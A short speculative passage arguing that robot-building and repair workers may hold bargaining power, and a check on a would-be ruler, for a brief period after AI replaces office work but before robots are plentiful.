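If AI has replaced most office work while robots are still scarce, manual workers may have the most bargaining power just before they lose it. Their pay could be high, and a strike could still stop the factories that make the robots. They could use that time to demand shares in those factories, or laws that keep control of military AI divided. The people who build and repair the robots would probably be among the last who could block a ruler by refusing to work, because a ruler who dismissed them too early would slowly lose the machines that had replaced everyone else.
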